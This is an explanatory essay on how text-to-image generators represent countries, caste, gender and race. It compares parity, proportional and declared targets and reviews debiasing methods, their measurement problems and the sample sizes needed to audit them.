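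Matching what is typical of a country can also conflict with showing what is distinctive about it. Most people on a Tokyo street wear clothes that would look ordinary in Berlin. If 2% of people there wear kimonos, a proportional target allows two kimonos in 100 pictures, and many of the other 98 might not look Japanese. Someone who types "a street in Japan" presumably wants to recognise Japan, which is a reason for generators to favour whatever sets the country apart, much as people do when they think of Florida as a state full of pensioners. *Exposing Blindspots* found that when models edited pictures to suit a country, they often relied on superficial signals such as flags.

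*ViSAGe* (Jha et al., 2024) tested whether default pictures of each nationality lean towards stereotypes by comparing them with pictures that included a stereotypical or a non-stereotypical attribute. The default pictures of Nigerians were slightly more similar to the stereotypical pictures (.93, where 1 means identical) than to the non-stereotypical ones (.90). For Algerians, the default pictures were slightly more similar to the non-stereotypical pictures (.89) than to the stereotypical ones (.87). Such small gaps are hard to interpret. But all the pictures of a nationality tended to be more alike for groups from the global south, which suggests that even prompts for non-stereotypical attributes changed those pictures less.

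### When one picture stands for a country

Suppose 30% of a country's streets look poor, and a generator matches that figure exactly. Three in ten people who ask for one picture will see only a poor street. That picture will barely affect how they see the country if they know it well, but it may become their whole idea of the place if they have seen almost nothing else of it. The same accurate share can therefore mislead foreigners more about Nigeria than about the US, which they have seen in hundreds of films.

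The Nigerian novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie described this in a 2009 talk as the danger of a single story. Her American roommate at university, who knew Africa only as a place of catastrophe, was surprised that Adichie spoke English well and assumed she couldn't use a stove. Adichie objected that stereotypes are incomplete, not that they are untrue. She admitted making the same mistake about Mexicans after following US news about immigration.

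Removing poverty from the pictures isn't a good answer either. FLUX.1, one of the generators tested in *GeoDiv*, made nearly everything look polished and well kept. Its pictures flatter poor countries but leave out people whose streets don't look like that. Four deliberately varied pictures would be better than one picture of either kind, though a user who needs only one will still pick one of the four.

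### Caste

Caste, the hereditary ranking of groups in South Asia, is a difficult case even with good data. For *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh (2024) generated 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion. When the prompt didn't mention caste, the model's images of an "Indian person" resembled its images of high-caste people. It showed Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest and once treated as untouchable, in rural areas and at protests.

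*Beyond Categories of Caste* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in December 2025. The prompts never mentioned caste. They used 16 names, some traditionally upper-caste, some lower-caste, some ambiguous and some without a surname, and asked for one person or a pair eating, studying, working, praying, living in a neighbourhood or living abroad. They produced 1,536 pictures.

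In one example, a person with an upper-caste name smiles on a clean street with flowers, while a person with a lower-caste name holds a broom on a dirty one. Gemini also put Hindu gods in the background of scenes unrelated to religion. The researchers interpreted the pictures closely instead of counting features, so the examples show that the problem exists in a recent system but not how often it occurs.

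A proportional target would be a poor remedy because caste isn't visible in a face. The Scheduled Castes, the official category that includes most Dalits, made up about 17% of India's population in the 2011 census. To make 17 of 100 pictured Indians recognisably Dalit, a generator would have to use signs such as worn clothes or a broom, which are the stereotypes that critics object to.

Accuracy can still help when the prompt names a person. Most of India's sewer cleaners are Dalits, but very few Dalits clean sewers, so the first fact doesn't make it accurate for a generator to show people with lower-caste names holding brooms.

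### What equal treatment of countries could mean

When a prompt names no place, a developer can apply equal shares by giving each country or region the same number of pictures. Equal shares are much less clearly defined for what those pictures contain, because nobody has a complete list of kinds of house or dress to divide equally. Dividing a short list equally would show rare types far too often.

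*GeoDiv* comes closest to such a target. Its researchers considered whether the ideal pictures would look affluent or cover the full range from poor to rich, and chose the full range in order to be inclusive. Their score for variety in wealth is

D = (eᴴ − 1) / (5 − 1)

where H is the entropy of the five wealth levels. It reaches 1 only when a fifth of the pictures show each level. Suppose the real shares in a country, from poorest to richest, are 10%, 30%, 40%, 15% and 5%. A generator that matched them exactly would score 0.76. To score 1, it would have to show luxury in a fifth of the scenes, in Nigeria and Japan alike, and the two countries would look equally rich. As a check for extreme sameness the score is useful, and the generators averaged only about 0.35. As a target it would erase real differences in wealth.

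Equal quality is a more sensible aim. People in every country should find that pictures of their country resemble it about equally well. A developer could test this with ratings like those of Basu, Babu and Pruthi. A developer could also require the same range of subjects everywhere, so that when the prompt leaves the choice open, a request for Lagos is as likely as one for London to produce an office, a market or a quiet suburb. Neither aim requires data on how many people in each country wear which clothes.

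### What the people in the pictures want

The obvious way to judge resemblance is to ask the people depicted. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) treated South Asian participants as experts on pictures of their own cultures. They conclude that generators can reproduce an outsider's view of South Asia, shaped by inequalities both within the region and between it and the rest of the world. A picture can therefore satisfy a country's dominant group and still misrepresent others who live there.

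People from the same country also disagree about which pictures look like it. In Basu, Babu and Pruthi's study, on average, 81% of a country's participants gave the most common rating to pictures of flags, but only 41% did for kitchens. Flags have an official design, while kitchens vary with income, region and age. An average rating for a picture of a kitchen can hide that it looks right to people in city flats and wrong to people in villages.

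Researchers who study caste disagree about remedies too. Ghosh wants designers to take caste into account but, according to Singh and colleagues, also warns that collecting caste data could increase discrimination. Singh and colleagues accept the warning but object to treating caste as a set of categories at all. They would test whether generators default to upper-caste Hindu customs when depicting South Asian food, culture or architecture.

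Insiders can also be wrong about what is average in their culture. The people in Terracciano and colleagues' study described their own cultures, and their descriptions were still unrelated to the personality test results. Residents know what their street looks like and which pictures insult them, but their impressions are a poor substitute for statistics on how common something is.

Some residents are also much harder to reach. *GeoDiv* asked people to rate the wealth shown in pictures of their own country, but left out Nigeria and Turkey because it couldn't find participants. Nigeria was one of the three countries that the generators made look poorest, and only software rated the wealth in its pictures, which are among the most disputed.

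## How a generator is steered to a target, and how closely it can be checked

Even after a developer chooses a population and a target, the generator's images may not match that target. Developers can rewrite the prompt, adjust the image as it is generated, or retrain the network. Researchers have used all three methods to bring skewed generators much closer to equal shares. They have rarely tested these methods against real occupational shares, and none of the experiments below measures how closely a method matched workforce figures across a list of jobs.

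### Rewriting the prompt

Nizam and Davis's system writes a separate prompt for each group and leaves the generator unchanged, so it works on closed commercial generators. The language model adds at most about half a second for each new prompt.

Nizam and Davis tried an equal target on 30 occupations, with 50 pictures per occupation from the original prompts and 50 from the rewritten ones. Software sorted the faces into the six Fitzpatrick skin types. In high-status jobs, the share of people with one light skin type fell from 69% with the original prompts to 27% with the rewritten ones, while the combined share of the two darkest types rose from less than 2% to 30%. Nizam and Davis also report a score based on squared gaps, but their score for the original high-status pictures is lower than these shares allow, so the shares are the better guide.

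Prompt words for some groups change the images more than words for others. In the same tests, EntiGen, an earlier prompt-based method, gave one of the two darkest skin types to 78% of the people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions rarely mention light skin, so asking for it has little effect, while asking for dark skin has a strong effect. A developer can therefore add words for each group in the target proportions and still miss the target.

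The paper reports no result for a purely proportional target. The closest target it tested was halfway between the language model's statistics and equal shares. With that target, people pictured in high-status jobs were 48% light-skinned, 26% medium and 26% dark. As intended, this was less skewed than the original pictures and more skewed than those made with the equal-shares target. But the target was set in racial groups and the result was measured in skin tones, so nobody can calculate how far the result was from the target.

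### Pushing on the picture as it forms

*Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) presents Fair Diffusion, which changes the denoising steps but not the prompt. At each step, a generator normally estimates the noise with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Fair Diffusion adds estimates for phrases such as "female person" and "male person", and moves the result towards one phrase and away from the other. It picks the direction at random for each picture, with odds that match the target. The female-to-male odds would be 50/50 for parity, or 7/93 to match the actual shares among orthopaedic surgeons.

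With equal odds, the method brought the median share of women to within 4 percentage points of 50%, both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female. Individual occupations still varied, and "dishwasher" was hard to correct because the word also means a machine. The program reuses the same starting noise, so the picture's composition stays mostly the same when the person changes. Friedrich and colleagues say a user could set the odds to 70/30 or to match a country's job statistics, but their experiments use only equal odds.

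*FairGen* (Kang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on longer prompts that describe whole scenes. Fair Diffusion hardly reduced the gender skew of Stable Diffusion 2 on these prompts. The paper also set six targets for the share of men, from 0% to 100%. Its own method came closest to all six, and a fine-tuned model came second for five. Only the ranking is usable, because some scores are impossible under the paper's own formula. With a 50% target, the gap from the target can't exceed 0.5, but the unmodified generator scores 0.73. The experiment also used the same target for every prompt, whereas a proportional target would differ between nurses and carpenters.

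FairGen also steers the denoising steps, and Kang and colleagues chose to steer the middle ones. When they steered only the first quarter of the steps, later steps largely undid the change. Steering only the last quarter produced pictures that matched their prompts less well.

### Reweighting hidden attributes

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, treat an unstated attribute such as gender as a hidden variable z. If y is the prompt and x the picture, then

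p(x | y) = Σ p(x | z, y) · p(z | y)

where the sum runs over all values of z. The factor p(x | z, y) describes how the generator draws, say, a woman doctor, and p(z | y) is how often the doctor is a woman. The generator's skew is in p(z | y), so Sakurai and Sato replace that factor with the target. In practice, their program draws a value of z at random with the target odds and adds words such as "gender: female" to the prompt, which makes it another form of prompt rewriting.

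They set the odds with

p(z | y) = exp(s(y, z)/T) / Σ exp(s(y, z′)/T)

where s is a score for how well a group fits the prompt and T is called the temperature. If s is the logarithm of the group's real share of the job, T = 1 gives a proportional target, and the odds approach parity as T grows. This is the formula for distribution sharpening with k = 1/T, so a temperature above 1 flattens shares instead of sharpening them.

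| Temperature | Women among orthopaedic surgeons | Women among doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (real shares) | 7% | 39% |
| 2 | 22% | 44% |
| 4 | 34% | 47% |
| No limit (equal shares) | 50% | 50% |

A developer could thus choose any compromise between the two targets by setting one number. But the formula needs a figure for every group. Sakurai and Sato's example includes non-binary chief executives, whom US labour statistics don't count. A group with a recorded share of zero would also stay at zero at any finite temperature.

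Their experiments use only the equal target. Without this target, about 86% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of chief executives most resembled white men. When GPT-4o listed the attributes to vary, no combination of gender and ethnicity exceeded 14%. The result depends heavily on that list, because only the listed groups get an equal share. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, listed only one gender for 35 of 131 occupations, and the pictures of nurses made with its help included very few men.

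Twenty people rated pictures from each version out of 5. For occupations, the GPT-4o version raised the average score for diversity from 2.8 to 3.9 and left image quality at about 4.0, but the score for following the prompt fell from 4.1 to 3.8. The method can also vary demographics when the user hasn't asked for a person. For the prompt "inspiration", GPT-4o proposed varying gender, race, age and profession, and the resulting pictures no longer conveyed inspiration.

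### Retraining the network towards a target

Shen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, change the generator's weights, so users can keep typing ordinary prompts. During training, the generator makes a batch of pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face belongs to each group. The program then draws one group label per picture at random from the target distribution and assigns them so that the pictures need to change as little as possible.

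Suppose the classifier gives four doctors a 90%, 40%, 20% and 10% chance of being women, and the program draws two "woman" labels and two "man" labels. The cheapest assignment gives "woman" to the first two pictures, so the second doctor has to change. The method averages over many such draws. Each picture i ends up with its most probable label yᵢ and a confidence cᵢ, and training reduces

L = (1/N) Σ 1[cᵢ ≥ C] · CE(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

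Here N is the number of pictures and h(xᵢ) is the classifier's estimate for picture xᵢ. CE, the cross-entropy, is large when that estimate gives the assigned label a low probability. The term 1[cᵢ ≥ C] drops pictures whose label is too uncertain. The target affects this loss only through the random labels, so a developer can switch from parity to another distribution by drawing the labels from that distribution. The full loss also penalises unrealistic faces and changes to the rest of the picture.

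Shen and colleagues tested the method on 50 occupations left out of training. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.67 to 0.23, equivalent to a change from an 84/16 split to about 62/38. They measured gender on 60 pictures per prompt, and with so few, even a perfectly balanced generator would show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance. When they trained on gender and race together, the gender gap fell to 0.16.

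They also tried an unequal target, with 25% of the people in every occupation aged about 40 or over. The retrained generator averaged 24.8%, but the original already averaged 20.2%, because it showed almost only older people in some jobs, such as senator, and almost only young people in others. Better evidence that the retraining worked is the fall in the standard deviation between occupations, from 26 points to 9. A uniform 25% is still not a proportional target, since real senators are much older than real bartenders.

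Correcting one attribute can shift others. When Shen and colleagues balanced only gender and race, the share of older people fell from 20% to 15%. Retraining didn't weaken the match between pictures and prompts. But when they retrained the image network instead of the text encoder, skin texture sometimes deteriorated, and some faces that the classifier labeled as one gender looked like the other to people. The generator had partly learned to produce faces that would get the intended label, instead of changing who appeared. An audit should therefore include human checks, especially if its classifier is similar to the one used in training.

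### Combinations of gender and race

A set of pictures can match its targets for gender and race separately and still leave out some combinations of the two. Suppose a developer wants 100 pictures of people, with equal numbers of women and men and equal numbers of Black and White people. Fifty pictures of Black women and 50 of White men would meet both targets, but the set would include no Black men or White women.

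| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| White | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

All the totals are right, but the set contains no Black men and no White women. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, propose a measure that can detect this:

MPR = max |average of c over the generated pictures − average of c over the reference|

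At its simplest, c is a yes-or-no question about a picture, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. The maximum is over all questions on a chosen list. If the list contains only "is this a woman?" and "is this person Black?", the set in the table scores 0. Adding "is this a Black man?" raises the score to 0.25, because Black men make up 25% of the reference and none of the set.

The reference can be anything, despite the word "proportional" in the measure's name. Jung and colleagues mostly use a collection of faces balanced by gender, race and age, which makes the measure a test of parity, but they suggest census or labour data for other uses. For a proportional target, the developer would also need figures for combinations of groups. If 39% of doctors are women and 5.8% are Black, multiplying the two gives 2.3% Black women, but the correct figure is 2.9% if half of Black doctors are women.

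For a handful of occupations, Fair Diffusion, set up to correct only gender, reduced the gender score by 77% but the combined score for gender, age and race by only 30%. Jung and colleagues then retrained a generator to reduce the largest gap they could find at each step. They kept earlier questions in memory, because otherwise the generator tended to lose its progress on gender when it moved on to race. This cut the gender score by 93% and the combined score by 87%, and pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before.

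They also give an example in which reaching parity means missing another target. The first programmers of ENIAC, an early American computer, were six women. Stable Diffusion's pictures of an ENIAC programmer mostly showed men. The share of women was 0.40 below parity and 0.69 below the share in the top 100 Google Images results. Fair Diffusion reduced the first gap to 0.03 but the second only to 0.32. These figures imply that about 80% of the people in the search results were women, so the search results weren't historically exact either.

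### What the labels measure

An audit of a racial target usually has to compare race with skin tone. Nizam and Davis put racial labels in their prompts because official statistics count people by race, but they measure skin tone in the images because software can estimate it. To convert a racial target into a skin-tone target, they would need to know how skin tones are distributed among, for example, Asian doctors, and workforce surveys don't record that. A parity target avoids this problem if the developer defines it in skin tones from the start, although lighting can still change the measurement.

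Merging labels can hide a failure to meet the target. Shen and colleagues found that classifiers struggled to tell some racial groups apart, so they put White, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one category. A generator could fill that category entirely with White people and still pass, although US statistics report Hispanic workers separately. Splitting one group between two labels can make the measured shares unstable. Sakurai and Sato labelled each picture by finding the most similar examples in a reference set that listed "White man" and "Caucasian man" separately. When they used five examples per picture, 49% of the unmodified generator's chief executives were labelled "Caucasian" men and 35% "White" men. When they used seven examples for the same pictures, the figures were 18% and 68%.

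Most gender classifiers offer only two options, and their mistakes affect the two targets differently. If software mislabels a fraction e of women and the same fraction of men, a true share p of women appears as

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If the error rate e is 5% for both women and men, a true share of 50% women is still measured as 50%, but a true share of 7% is measured as 11.3%. A generator that exactly matched the 7% share of women in orthopaedic surgery would therefore seem to show too many women. Checking more pictures won't fix this, so an auditor has to estimate the error rate from pictures that people have labelled and then correct the result. If the error rates for women and men differ, measurements of an equal split will be wrong too.

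Some prompts have no base rate to check against. No workforce survey covers "a happy person", for example. For such prompts, Nizam and Davis instruct their language model to report zero confidence instead of inventing figures, and the system then falls back to equal shares. A supporter of real shares could instead use a country's general population as the target.

### Small sets and large samples

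Most users see only a few pictures at a time, and small sets vary a lot by chance. If each picture independently shows a member of a group with probability p, the group is missing from a set of n pictures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With the 5.8% share of Black doctors in Nizam and Davis's example, a generator that matches the target perfectly still produces no Black doctor in about 30% of sets of 20. With parity among four groups, about 0.3% of such sets have no Black doctor.

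If a generator draws men 90% of the time, a set of four pictures will show only men 66% of the time. If it draws men and women equally often, this will happen 6% of the time. Four men in a row therefore suggest bias but don't prove it. If a million people each requested four pictures from a balanced generator, about 62,500 would get four men, and any of them could post the result as evidence of bias.

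Kang and colleagues reduce this randomness with a program that groups similar prompts, records the demographics of the people already drawn for each group of prompts, and steers the next picture towards a demographic that is below its target share. With a proportional target for orthopaedic surgeons, about one picture in fourteen would show a woman, even if each user asked for only four pictures. The drawback is that the program has to store a numerical summary of what users ask for, which reduces their privacy.

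Checking a generator takes many more pictures than using it. To estimate a share p to within d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

pictures. For a 50% share and a margin of 5 points, that is 384. With 50 pictures per occupation, as in several of the audits described earlier, the margin is about 14 points. A 7% share needs only 100 pictures for a 5-point margin, but a range from 2% to 12% is too wide to be much use. Narrowing it to 2 points either way takes about 625.

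Telling which of two targets a generator is following takes fewer pictures when the targets are far apart. Ten pictures are usually enough to distinguish a generator that draws 7% of surgeons as women from one that draws 50%. For doctors, where the targets are 39% and 50% women, it takes about 160.

### Naming a target and setting a pass mark

Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", where researchers name an ideal and measure the distance to it, from "threshold fairness", where they also set how large a distance is acceptable. A target is enough to compare generators or diagnose a problem, but a claim that a generator is fair or fit for release also needs a threshold, because otherwise any improvement could count as success. Smith and colleagues note that Shen's and Jung's teams define targets but set no threshold, and also want tests of debiasing to cover image quality, prompt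 fidelity, unfamiliar prompts and side effects, since a method can bring the demographic shares closer to the target while making the pictures worse.

Every pass mark needs a tolerance and a rule for handling chance. A strict rule would pass a generator only if the whole 95% confidence interval falls inside the tolerance. With 384 pictures and a tolerance of 5 points, even a perfectly balanced generator would almost always fail, because the interval extends about 5 points on either side of the measured share. For such a generator to pass 95% of the time, the auditor needs about 1,540 pictures per prompt, or 384 if the tolerance is 10 points.

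The other requirements depend on the target.

| Target | What the auditor must fix before counting |
|---|---|
| Parity | The list of groups, the reason for choosing them, and which combinations count |
| Proportional | The population, year and source, labels that match the source, and a tolerance small enough for rare groups |
| Declared | The shares, who set them and when, and which pictures they cover |

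A developer has to record a declared target before generating the pictures, because otherwise it could declare whatever came out to be the target. If the developer promised exact quotas, a user can check a set by counting. If it promised only odds, one user's set may be too small to test statistically, so an auditor has to pool many sets made with the same target.

The tolerance also affects how much the choice of target matters. With a tolerance of 6 points, the share of generated doctors who are women can be 33% to 45% under a proportional target and 44% to 56% under parity, so a generator whose true share was between 44% and 45% would meet both. For orthopaedic surgeons, the two ranges would overlap only if the tolerance were more than 21 points.
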